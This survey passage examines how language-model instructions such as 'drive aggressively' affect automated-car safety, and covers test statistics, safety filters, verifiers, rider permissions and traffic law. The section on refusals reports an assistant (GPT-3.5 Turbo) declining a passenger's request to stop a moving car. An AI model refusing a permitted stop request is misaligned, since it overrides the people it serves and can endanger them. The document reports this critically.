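Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, describes a Belgian road-safety group's test in which FSD broke the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it drove through around Brussels. It also tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. The group would need to drive the same streets under several profiles to link such behaviour to one of them.

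Tesla's robotaxis have drawn a similar complaint. In October 2026, NHTSA (2026) began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The review covers about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents and no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, and it has not found that the cars speed. Because a robotaxi's passenger isn't supervising the driving, the usual reply that the human driver is responsible doesn't apply.

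### Safety claims and the missing comparison

Tesla has repeatedly told investors and the public that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) called the analysis behind this claim weak and misleading, citing a Reuters investigation. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) report that federal filings list one of the company's driver-assistance systems as engaged in each crash. Such records don't easily settle the dispute, partly because redactions limit what outsiders can learn from them.

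Even a reliable overall crash rate wouldn't show how driving style affects safety. If most people used Sloth or Chill, FSD could have a good average record while Mad Max had a poor one. Crash rates for each profile would be more useful, and a large fleet could provide enough data to calculate them.

Suppose cars crash once per million kilometres under a gentle profile and 1.5 times per million under Mad Max. Researchers would need about 80 million kilometres under each profile to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. No test track could provide that, but if a tenth of the 2.88 million cars in the federal investigation drove 30 kilometres a day under one profile, and another tenth did the same under the other, each group would cover the distance in a little over nine days.

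The comparison would still be unfair if different kinds of drivers chose different profiles. People who pick Mad Max may drive more on motorways, watch the road more or less closely, or intervene later. Studies of speed among human drivers have the same problem. Comparing the same people on the same roads before and after they switched profiles would help, although they might switch because they were in a hurry or the traffic had changed.

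Tesla could also compare all new owners who started before the default changed from Standard to Sloth with all those who started after, whatever profile they later selected. These owners didn't choose their default, but software updates over the same period would complicate the result. Randomly assigning new owners one of the two defaults, on the same software version, would avoid that problem.

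## Testing a style instruction before use

To compare two driving styles fairly, testers can put the same car in the same simulated scenes and change only the instruction. Before they count crashes, they should check that the instruction changes the driving at all.

### Whether the car responds to the words

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language-action models on pairs of requests for the same scene. Both requests were feasible, but carrying out one ruled out the other, such as following a vehicle or passing it. A model that always follows would succeed on half of these requests even if it ignored the wording, so the study also counted how often a model carried out both requests in a pair, in separate runs. In 2,304 CARLA runs, six systems carried out 118 requests, and only eight of those successes belonged to a completed pair.

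A model can have this problem and still get a high driving score. In scenes reconstructed from real roads, Alpamayo 1.5 never crashed or left the road and scored 97 out of 100 for driving, but it completed none of the instruction pairs. SimLingo hardly reacted when researchers named a style in its prompt, but it completed one pair, driving at 3 to 7 km/h when asked to and at 8 to 12 km/h when asked for that instead. If a style word has no effect, a numerical request may still work.

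Metamorphic testing suits style instructions because it checks how the output changes when the input changes, so it doesn't need a single correct path to compare the driving with. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (Valle, Segura and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five models in 9,320 pairs of simulated runs. Replacing "pick the apple" with "grab the apple" should keep the robot's path within a set tolerance, while "don't pick the apple" should change it by more than that. For driving, "drive carefully" should produce about the same speeds and headways as "drive cautiously", and "drive aggressively" should produce higher speeds and usually shorter headways. Repeating one prompt several times shows how much the driving varies when the wording stays the same, which gives a sensible tolerance.

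A simple way to check the order is to count the scenes in which the aggressive car is faster than the conservative one. If the instruction had no effect, this would happen in about half of the scenes, and a result of 70 out of 100 would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Speed, headway and lane changes need separate counts because they don't always change together. For instance, the aggressive agent trained with GPT-3.5's advice was the fastest but rarely changed lanes.

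### How many runs a crash comparison needs

*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system in which GPT-4o proposes manoeuvres and a separate program checks them. One version finished 30 highway runs without a collision in each of three traffic settings. But after 30 clean runs, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit for the true crash rate is still 9.5 per cent. A car that crashes in 10 per cent of runs has a 4 per cent chance of completing 30 in a row without a crash (0.9³⁰ = 0.042).

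Even that assumes 30 independent runs, but Lin and colleagues ran each of ten starting scenes three times. If the repeats always ended the same way, the test amounts to ten runs, and the upper limit is 26 per cent.

Comparing two styles takes far more runs. If their true crash rates are p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation is

runs per style = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none. For crash rates of 2 and 4 per cent, this works out to 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 runs per style. Most of the experiments on driving styles used between 20 and 220.

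Running both styles in the same scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed. If the aggressive car crashes in every scene where the conservative car does, about 390 scenes are enough. If crashes in the two sets of runs are unrelated, using the same scenes doesn't reduce the number. The number needed is probably somewhere in between, depending on how much the model's choices vary across repeated runs of the same scene.

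When a model writes the driving program, repeated runs of the same program aren't independent evidence about the instruction. Suppose testers generate 20 programs and run each 57 times, for a total of 1,140 runs. If a tenth of the variation in crashes comes from differences between programs, those runs give only as much information as about 170 independent ones. Running a single program 1,140 times would give a good estimate of how that program behaves, but wouldn't show how the next program the model writes will behave.

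### Near misses and hard scenes

Near misses are more common than crashes, so a tester can compare styles with fewer runs by counting them. If 10 per cent of conservative runs and 20 per cent of aggressive runs include a near miss, about 200 runs per style are enough to detect the difference. *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a run came to breaking a rule, and this works for traffic rules as well as collisions. A car that reaches 50 km/h where the limit is 60 has a margin of 10, and a margin of zero or less counts as a violation. A tester can define a near miss as any margin below a chosen value.

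Comparing near misses shows which style is safer only if near misses lead to crashes equally often under both styles. An alert driver who leaves small gaps may have many near misses but few crashes, while a model that fails to detect a stationary lorry may hit it without having had any near misses before.

Using deliberately hard scenes also reduces the number of runs needed. If the car ahead brakes sharply in every scene and the crash rates rise to 20 and 40 per cent, about 80 runs per style are enough. To convert these rates into a risk on ordinary roads, testers also need to know how often such scenes occur. A 40 per cent crash rate in a situation that arises once in 10,000 trips adds 4 crashes per 100,000 trips.

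Hard scenes can also remove the choice that the instruction affects. If every run starts 30 metres behind a car that is about to brake, the aggressive agent has no chance to follow too closely beforehand. The scene should start early enough for the agent to choose its speed and gap under each style.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to test short parts of a drive and combine the results. *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) compares this method with testing whole drives. For one sequence of four parts, the combined results gave a 61.6 per cent chance of meeting a safety rule, while whole drives gave 53.8 per cent. An error of 7.8 percentage points would hide the difference between crash rates of 2 and 4 per cent.

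### Comparing styles at the same speed

If the aggressive instruction does reduce safety, the cause may be speed alone. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues controlled for speed when comparing comfort with Driving Score. They predicted both from each model's speed relative to traffic, subtracted the predictions and correlated what was left. With their corrected comfort score, the correlation changed from −0.42 to +0.45. With only eight models, a correlation that large would arise by chance about one time in three. Only a correlation stronger than about 0.75 would have been statistically significant, so they could have missed a moderate conflict between comfort and good driving.

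Matching runs by speed after the test can mislead when the instruction itself changes the speed. If an aggressive run and a conservative run both averaged 25 m/s, traffic probably held up the aggressive car, while the conservative one had a clear road. A better test is to repeat the aggressive run with the speed capped at the conservative car's. If near misses stay high under the cap, the instruction is also doing something else, such as shortening gaps. If they fall to the conservative level, speed explains the increase. That result doesn't make the instruction any safer to use, because passengers will ride without the cap.

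Comparisons between prompt versions need to measure near misses or headways rather than crashes, because telling a 3 per cent crash rate from a 4 per cent one would take about 5,300 runs per version.

### Other words, other models, another try

A passenger won't necessarily use the words that the developer tested. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) rewrote navigation instructions for two driving models and replayed the same CARLA routes. On short routes, paraphrasing lowered LMDrive's Driving Score from 70.4 to 55.5. Its infraction score hardly changed, so the drop came mostly from unfinished routes rather than more rule-breaking. On longer routes, paraphrasing raised LMDrive's score from 35.6 to 40.8, and adding typing errors raised it to 45.1. Typing errors are unlikely to make a car drive better, so some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, which a developer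 could measure by repeating the runs with the original wording.

The share of results that change with the wording can also be misleading, because it can be low when a system fails most requests however they are worded. In the tests by You and colleagues, rewording changed SimLingo's result for only 9 of 128 requests. But SimLingo succeeded on only 15 requests under at least one wording, and those 9 made up 60 per cent of them. No system completed both requests of a pair under all three wordings.

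*OGAM* (2026) uses 13 types of paraphrase for robot instructions, three that rename the object and ten that rephrase the action. Style words are harder to paraphrase. "Assertively" may be a milder request than "aggressively", and a model that drives more gently in response has understood it correctly. People should therefore rate the rewordings for strength before the test. If passengers can speak several languages, each language needs its own test runs, because some older models merged more boldly in Chinese and French than in English.

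A new model version also needs a new test. *Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (Gan, Dao and Zettsu, 2025) had five models read descriptions of 1,000 real near misses and recommend a manoeuvre. Adding information about the type of risk to the prompt raised Gemma 2's agreement with the human driver from 89.3 to 91.8 per cent, but lowered Phi-4's from 89.4 to 88.5. Phi-4's drop is small enough to be chance, but a prompt that clearly helps one model may still do nothing for another.

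The same model can also give a good answer once and a bad one the next time. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write rules that change Apollo's planner settings after a crash or traffic violation. They generated 20 sets of rules for each of eight scenes. The share of sets that fixed the problem ranged from 15 to 100 per cent and averaged 51 per cent. They also report a pass rate of 100 per cent for every scene, but this covers only the rules that had already worked. A developer who tests one good answer and then has the model write a new one for each passenger has not tested the answers passengers will get.

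### Combinations

An instruction that is safe on a dry, quiet road may be dangerous when the passenger is late and it is raining. Three styles, three urgency cues, three kinds of weather and three traffic densities make 81 combinations. A covering array is a smaller set of tests that includes every pair of conditions, such as "aggressive" with rain or rain with dense traffic, and here it needs nine tests. Those nine include only a third of the three-way combinations, so they could miss a fault that appears only when an aggressive instruction, a late passenger and rain occur together.

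To show that rain makes the aggressive instruction worse, testers have to compare the instruction's effect in the wet with its effect in the dry. This takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting a single effect of the same size. It is more practical to look for combinations of instruction and driving conditions with unusually many near misses and retest those in new scenes.

### Reading the rules for missing cases

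Reading an instruction can reveal faults that a passed test misses. One set of rules in *FixDrive* prevented a collision at a junction in every repeat of the scene. It sets the following distance to 10 metres whenever the vehicle ahead is less than 10 metres away. By the stopping formula, with the reaction time and braking from its first example, 10 metres is enough only up to about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h). Apollo's initial maximum planning speed in these tests was 72 km/h, at which the car needs 28 metres. The rule also takes effect only after the car is already too close. Unless another part of Apollo keeps a longer distance, the repair is unsafe on a faster road.

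Missing requirements cause similar faults. In *Automating Automotive Software Development* (2025), a language model had to write emergency-braking code that calculated the time to collision. The code worked only after the researchers specified that the program should calculate relative speed from two distance measurements and the time between them. The car then braked for a stationary obstacle in CARLA. An inspector could reasonably ask what the code does when the obstacle is moving or one measurement is missing.

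A solver could search Zeng and colleagues' decision trees for any combination of speeds and distances in which the program returns "faster" although the gap is shorter than the stopping formula requires. The inspector could then examine any exact example it found.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof shows that a stated property holds in every case a model of the world allows, which no number of test runs can do. The proof doesn't cover anything missing from the property or wrong in the model. For example, a proof that a car keeps its distance assumes that the car has detected the vehicle ahead and that its brakes work as specified.

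*STADA* (2026) reports that its logical language can express 110 of the 114 applicable rules in Virginia's traffic code. It generates test scenes from rules written in this language. The tests show whether a car obeyed a rule in those scenes, but they don't prove that it always will.

*SanDRA* checks GPT-4o's proposals while the car is driving. It translates each proposed manoeuvre into logic, adds German traffic rules, and calculates which positions and speeds the car could reach without touching another vehicle. If none remain, it rejects the manoeuvre. In one example, GPT-4o was given the command "drive faster" as the car approached a junction. Its first two choices involved moving into the right lane, and *SanDRA* rejected both because they led to a collision. The third, slowing down in lane, avoided a collision but couldn't satisfy the rules on safe distance and unnecessary braking together,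 so the car stopped.

Lin and colleagues also tried "driving aggressively", "driving cautiously", and no command in 800 recorded city scenes. On average, at least one of GPT-4o's three proposals was safe in 99.8 per cent of cases, and results were best with the cautious command. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths, so the test couldn't measure how they would have reacted to an aggressive car.

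The guarantee depends heavily on the program's assumptions about other drivers. The car avoided a collision in 72 of 90 highway runs when the program planned for other drivers' most likely behaviour and didn't check traffic rules. It avoided collisions in all 90 runs when the program allowed for every behaviour possible under its model, though that check covered only the next 1.6 seconds and relied on a fallback manoeuvre after that.

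Adding the traffic rules to this stricter check reduced the distance travelled by 16 to 25 per cent, depending on the setting. Even then, the car obeyed all three rules in only about two-thirds of time steps. Many runs started with the car already too close to the one ahead, which the check could not prevent because it verifies only future manoeuvres.

Verification can also fail without showing that the code is wrong. In *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), a prover confirmed that the reference version of one vehicle module met its specification, but couldn't confirm this for versions written by language models. The prover had only 2 seconds for each condition. The generated code may have been faulty, or just harder to prove correct.

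A proof may cover only a simplified model of the software. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) proves properties of a model, then monitors the real controller in simulation to check that it meets the model's constraints. If the controller breaks one, the proof no longer applies to it.

### A test plan for one pair of prompts

Suppose a passenger can say "drive conservatively" or "drive aggressively", and a language model then sets a highway planner's target speed, time headway and smallest acceptable gap for a lane change. A developer wants to know whether both prompts are ready to be tested on a closed track with a safety driver. Each test run sends the model a new request, so the results reflect how much its answers vary.

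Before the first run, the developer writes down the exact prompts, the model version, the scenes and the criteria below. A near miss is any moment when the car needs to brake harder than 6 m/s² to avoid a collision.

| Check | Amount of testing | Pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 200 replies per prompt | No value is missing, and every headway meets the stopping formula at the chosen speed |
| Order | 100 scenes, both prompts | The aggressive car is faster in at least 70 |
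| Rewording | Four rewordings of each prompt, one in a second language, in the same 100 scenes | Every aggressive wording is faster on average than every conservative one |
| Hard scenes | 200 scenes, both prompts | The upper 95% limit for the increase in near misses is below 10 percentage points |
| Combinations | Three urgency cues, dry or wet, light or dense traffic; 50 scenes each, both prompts | No more than 10 near misses in any set of 50 |
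| Ordinary traffic | 1,140 runs per prompt | No more than 5 crashes under either prompt |

The plan takes 4,880 runs. Another 200 runs of the hard scenes, with the aggressive car's speed capped, would help explain any increase in near misses but wouldn't affect the verdict.

If the order check fails, the developer should stop, because the remaining comparisons would not measure the effect of driving style. A failed combination is less conclusive, because with 24 sets of runs and a true near-miss rate of 10 per cent in each, there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one set will exceed the limit by luck. The developer should repeat that combination in 200 new scenes and apply the criterion for hard scenes.

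If a car crashes no more than five times in 1,140 runs, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its true crash rate is below 1 per cent per run. This test is demanding, because a car with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would fail it about half the time. It is still far too lenient for public roads, where one crash in every hundred short trips would be intolerable.

After a failure, the developer may change the prompt, but should then repeat the whole plan in new scenes, because a prompt can be fitted to the scenes used to test it. Kirchner and Knoll (2025), in *Generating Automotive Code*, recommend withholding the details of failed unit tests from a model that writes driving software, so that it doesn't fit its code to them. Even with new scenes, repeated attempts make it more likely that a prompt will pass by luck. A car with a true crash rate of 1 per cent has about a 3 per cent chance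 of passing the ordinary-traffic check in one attempt, but about a 26 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten. The developer should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance and report all of them.

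## Limits that hold whatever the instruction says

Testing can't cover everything a passenger might say or every way a model might misread it. Engineers can instead set risk limits outside the instruction, so that a passenger's words only select among acceptable ways of driving. How well this works depends on where in the system engineers apply the limits, what they assume about the road, and who can change the limits.

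### A safety filter in code

Suppose a passenger travelling at 30 m/s asks for aggressive driving, and the model outputs a headway of 0.8 seconds, or 24 metres. A filter uses the larger of this gap and the one the stopping formula requires, whatever style the passenger asked for. With the reaction time and braking from the formula's first example, the required gap is 48.75 metres, so the filter raises the headway to about 1.6 seconds. It would leave a headway of 2 seconds unchanged.

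The filter has to repeat the calculation as speeds change. If the car ahead slows to 25 m/s, the required gap grows to 66 metres until the car behind slows down too. The filter also can't create distance instantly. A car that is 24 metres behind another and drives 2 m/s slower needs about 12 seconds to open the missing 25 metres, so it is much better to block the request before the car closes the gap.

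In *Sustained Heterogeneity*, Qi and Guan (2026) put a filter between a language model and 22 simulated cars on a 230-metre ring road. The prompt asked for steady driving at about 30 km/h and told the model never to hit the car ahead. Every half second, the model chose a change in each car's target speed. The filter, separate code that the prompt could not change, then limited the acceleration to avoid a collision, with stronger overrides for shrinking gaps and emergencies.

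The traffic still formed stop-and-go waves. Speeds varied at least 5.8 times as much as in the comparison runs with conventional driving models, even though every car had the same instruction. At the highest traffic density, the waves appeared once the language model controlled five of the 22 cars (about 23 per cent). At less than half that density, they didn't appear at all. A filter that checks one car's gap can't prevent the waves, because each car can avoid hitting the one ahead and still make the one behind brake harder.

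The cars on the ring were also much closer together than the stopping formula allows. The gaps between them were about 6 metres at the start, but the formula's first example would require nearly 10 metres at that speed. The simulation's conventional car-following software used a headway setting of only 0.3 seconds. A filter that is "collision-free" in a simulator can therefore still let a real car tailgate.

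### What a filter assumes, and what it can hide

A filter relies on the car's sensors. If they miss a stationary lorry, the filter will approve driving into it. It also relies on assumptions about how hard each car can brake. If a wet road reduces the following car's braking from 6 to 5 m/s², but the car ahead has better tyres and still brakes at 8, the required gap becomes 64 metres, 15 more than the filter in the example would leave.

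Stricter assumptions make the car more cautious. When Lin and colleagues added traffic rules to their strictest safety check, the car covered less distance because it used emergency braking more often. In the lightest traffic, the share of time steps in which it used its emergency fallback rose from 3.8 to 25.9 per cent. Without those rules, the strict check protected the car from the vehicle ahead but often caused needless hard braking, which can create problems for the driver behind. The car obeyed the rule against such braking in only 16 of 30 steps on average, compared with 24 for DiLu, which had no such check.

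A filter can also make a poor driving model look good. With its fixed rules in place, RESPOND completed every run on the four-lane road. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules, the language model attempted unsafe lane changes in 20 to 30 per cent of high-risk cases. Crash counts alone would not have shown how much the car depended on the rules, or what might happen in a situation they didn't cover.

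Developers should therefore record how often the filter intervenes under each style and how large the corrections are. They should also run the model without the filter in simulation. But the model doesn't always cause a high intervention rate, since a run may begin with the cars already too close together.

### Choosing from tested settings

Engineers can also avoid unsafe requests by letting the model choose only from settings they have already tested, such as the parameter sets that Bi and colleagues prepared for Apollo. In *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, the model chooses an aggressive or a conservative planning mode and recommends speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. That gives six possible outputs, few enough to test each one thoroughly.

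Other systems allow more variety. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (2026) has the model output a short series of moves and a driving style, which the software converts into a reference speed. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the model arranges five behaviours in sequence: keeping the lane, changing lanes to the left, changing lanes to the right, accelerating and braking. Conventional software plans the path and controls the car. Even so, five behaviours can form 625 four-step sequences, so testing each behaviour separately doesn't cover every result.

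A range of permitted values offers less protection than a list of tested combinations. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini set six weights from 1 to 10, which allows a million combinations of whole numbers. In their merging test, one set of weights within the range led to a collision.

The language model must also be unable to change the limits. Baumann, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models*, used language models to adjust the controller of a one-tenth-scale car. The controller uses model predictive control, repeatedly planning a short stretch of driving and carrying out the first step. It always keeps within limits on speed, steering and distance from the edge. The researchers rely on these limits for safety, but the language model can rewrite them. When told "Reverse the car!", it set both the minimum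 and maximum speed to −1 m/s. That was the right response, but the controller would follow a mistaken limit just as strictly.

Small models could also misjudge the effect of a setting. In simulation, Phi-3-mini responded to the instruction "Reduce jerkyness!" by choosing settings that increased the car's typical acceleration from 1.5 to 11.8 m/s². When given written hints about the controller, the same model reduced it to 0.3 m/s².

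### Predictive control with a verifier

An early experiment, in *Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), combined predictive control with a way to reject the language model's choice. GPT-4 read a description of a three-lane highway and chose a lane. The controller then searched for the smoothest, fastest plan that stayed in that lane and kept a minimum distance from every position another vehicle in the lane might occupy. If no such plan existed, the software told GPT-4 to choose again. If no lane worked, the car stayed in its current lane and braked.

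The verified car had no collisions in five runs. *Drive Like a Human*, the older system used for comparison, crashed in four of its five, and an error in calling the model affected the other. The verified car also averaged a slightly higher speed, 34.3 m/s compared with 31.9 m/s. But with only five runs, its true crash rate could still be as high as 45 per cent. The two systems also used different controllers, so the verifier may not explain the whole difference.

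The verifier works only if the other vehicles are within their predicted positions, which the researchers assumed. The emergency braking ignored the car behind because the researchers designed their own car to drive faster than the others. The assumption that their car is faster would be least reliable under a conservative instruction, because the car behind would then be more likely to be the faster one. The experiment didn't test any style instructions.

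Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, later tested aggressive and conservative requests directly. Their language model turns the rider's words into a limit on how far the car may stray from the centre of its lane. The controller estimates the probability P that the car will stay within that limit over a set period. It then allows only steering and acceleration that satisfy

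expected change in P per unit of time ≥ −a × (P − 0.9),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. If P is 0.96 and a is 0.5, P may fall by at most 0.03 per unit of time. The permitted fall shrinks to zero as P approaches 0.9. The researchers prove that if P starts above 0.9 and the controller always meets this condition, the expected value of P never drops below 0.9.

They simulated an icy road and asked first for an aggressive ride, then for a conservative one.

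| Language model | Average speed (m/s) | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2 → 7.7 | 99 → 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 → 6.9 | 99 → 96% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 8.5 → 7.2 | 100 → 100% |

The aggressive request made the car faster without a clear loss of safety. When the user wrongly said that the icy road was dry, safety rates were still between 94 and 100 per cent on the first run, because the car kept measuring the road's grip as it drove. They were 100 per cent on the second run, when the model could also use data from the first.

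These results cover only lane keeping with no other traffic. The limit can also be very loose. Some of the team's other tests let the car stray 3, 5 or 10 metres from the centre, and a car 3 metres from the centre of an ordinary lane is already in the next one. If the researchers judged each run against its own limit, they held the conservative runs to a stricter standard, which might explain Gemini's 96 per cent.

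### Risk estimates that inform or veto

A model can't account for a danger it hasn't detected, so some systems calculate the danger separately. *SafeDrive* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2024) does this for GPT-4. Its software maps where the car is likely to go, multiplies that likelihood by a penalty for each object in the way, and adds up the results. It makes a similar calculation for vehicles behind. It then labels each nearby vehicle as low, medium or high risk and includes the labels in the prompt.

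The researchers tested GPT-4 on recorded traffic, with and without the labels and a memory of similar past scenes. An action counted as safe if it didn't disrupt other vehicles, for example by making one brake suddenly.

| Recorded scenes | GPT-4 alone | With memory | With risk labels | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections | 77% | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Highways | 77% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
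| Roundabouts | 69% | 81% | 100% | 100% |

The improvement is large, but the tests were probably small. Most of the roundabout percentages are consistent with a test of 26 scenes, and a system that acts unsafely in as many as 11 per cent of scenes could plausibly get a perfect score on 26. The memory also stored corrected answers from the same sets of recordings as the test scenes, so later scenes may have resembled ones the system had already learned from. GPT-4 took about 19 to 24 seconds to respond, and a car at 30 m/s travels around 600 metres in that time.

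Risk labels alone may have made the model too cautious. They reduced how often GPT-4 chose the same action as the human driver, from 68 to 63 per cent at intersections and from 70 to 61 per cent on highways. Adding the memory raised agreement to about 86 per cent in both settings. The labels are also relative. A vehicle was labelled "high" if its score was in the top 30 per cent of a large sample, even if a crash was unlikely.

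A more basic weakness is that the model can ignore the labels. When Zhou and colleagues changed the prompt to emphasise risk, the car began moving aside for a faster vehicle behind it. A passenger's demand for speed could plausibly have the opposite effect. PADriver rated the danger of each action but still chose riskier actions in its fast mode.

Risk estimates have more power in RESPOND, where a high one overrides the passenger's style, though possibly too late to prevent a crash. Chen and colleagues also tested RESPOND, without a style instruction, on 53 risky lane changes by human drivers on real highways. Experts judged its proposed action safer than the driver's in 45 cases, about equal in five and worse in three. When the researchers removed the numerical risk values from the prompt, the share judged safer fell from 84.9 to 72.6 per cent (although 72.6 per cent of 53 is not a whole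 number of cases). The experts could see RESPOND's risk estimates, which may have influenced them, and nobody could observe what its proposed actions would have led to.

The estimates measure a vehicle's risk mainly from its front, so they can misjudge long lorries. RESPOND also marks the space just ahead as safe if there is no vehicle within 30 metres. By the first stopping example, 30 metres is enough to stop from speeds of up to about 21 m/s, which covers the system's average speeds in the simulator. At higher speeds, a vehicle more than 30 metres away could still be a danger, and another part of the system would have to detect it.

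The prompt's instruction to keep up with surrounding traffic, meant to prevent excessive caution, also caused problems. It stopped the model from driving needlessly slowly in simulation, but some nearby vehicles in the real recordings were unusually fast, and the instruction sometimes led the model to accelerate when it shouldn't have.

### When the model refuses

The model itself might also refuse an unsafe request. In *DriveSafe*, Kumar, Tapwal and Maple (2026) listed 129 risks for in-car assistants and wrote a prompt for each. They gave prompts to six older models and counted a response as a refusal if the model declined or steered the user towards something safer. The table shows the refusal rates.

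| Model | Technical | Business | Societal | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 19% | 17% | 43% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 33% | 14% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 50% | 29% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 55% | 67% | 86% | 40% |
| Mistral Small | 19% | 17% | 14% | 10% |

Some of these differences are based on very few prompts. Nearly all the percentages fit a set of 31 technical, 12 business, 7 societal and 10 ethical prompts, a total of 60 rather than 129. If those counts are right, the gap between 0 and 86 per cent is the difference between none and six of the seven societal prompts. Kumar and colleagues say they didn't intend to rank the models.

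The prompts also differ from commands to a car. In one, the user asks the model to assess how safe automated vehicles are, in a way that encourages vague and contradictory claims. A model's refusal to write that answer is weak evidence that it would refuse to follow another car too closely. Still, the results suggest that developers shouldn't rely on refusals as the only protection.

The problem persists in newer models. GPT-6 Astra's willingness to control a real car, for example, depended on the wording of its instructions and on its tools. Refusing can also be dangerous once a car is moving, as when GPT-3.5 Turbo declined a request to stop. If a model refuses a change of driving style, ordinary software should keep driving with the last approved settings. Requests to stop need a separate route to that software so the language model can't block them.

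### Who may change the style

A sensible arrangement is to let the developer set the outer limits on how the car drives and let everyone else only tighten them. A fleet operator could remove the aggressive style from its taxis, an owner could lower the top speed for family trips, and a passenger could ask for a gentler ride, but none of them could shorten the minimum headway. The main reason to stop riders from loosening these limits is that other road users bear much of the risk but have no say in the instruction.

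Several experimental systems don't keep these roles separate. Baumann and colleagues let users write the notes that tell the model what counts as a normal speed or a safe distance. Wang, Deng and colleagues let the user set the required probability of staying safe, which was 0.9 in the formula above. A passenger may reasonably choose a brisker ride, but shouldn't be able to change what the system counts as safe.

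Chen and colleagues suggest that riders could transfer their driving profiles between vehicles. A profile learned in a small car might make a loaded van with weaker brakes accelerate at a gap that is too short for it. The new vehicle should therefore keep its own limits and apply only the preferences that fit within them.

Asking the rider to approve a change doesn't solve this. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues have the rider confirm a plain-language description, which is a good way to catch misunderstandings, but the rider doesn't see the settings and can't notice a change the description leaves out. They acknowledge concerns that a model's explanations may be unfaithful, and they let riders make further corrections while the car is driving. Even when the description is accurate, the rider's approval only establishes what the rider wants, and the rider can't consent on behalf of a cyclist.

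### What the law requires in every style

An automated car must obey traffic law even when told to drive aggressively. The German rule that Lin and colleagues translated into logic requires drivers to leave enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The stopping formula expresses much the same requirement in numbers.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways. While active, a system must obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. The original version, which covered speeds up to 60 km/h, also set minimum headways, rising from 1 second at about 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in, the car may follow more closely for a short time, but it must restore the gap without braking harshly, except in an emergency.

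EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to comply with local traffic rules, drive at safe speeds and keep appropriate distances from other road users. They must also adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow, so a conservative style that blocks the road could also conflict with the regulation.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be acceptably safe and to have an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes an authorised company responsible instead. That company would have a strong reason not to let passengers choose an illegal driving style.

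In the United States, federal safety standards mostly concern equipment, while the states write traffic law. California requires developers to certify that they have designed their automated cars to obey its vehicle code. Since July 2026, its police have also been able to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Federal regulators can still act against a dangerous feature. In 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to disable a function that let them roll slowly through some stop signs, even though human drivers were responsible for supervising the cars.

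On expressways, China's traffic regulations require a vehicle travelling faster than 100 km/h to stay at least 100 metres behind the one ahead. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), that is a headway of 3.3 seconds. The filter in the first example would raise an aggressive request from 24 to 49 metres, which is still less than half the legal distance. A developer therefore needs to set the minimum gap to the distance the law requires or the distance the car needs to stop, whichever is larger.
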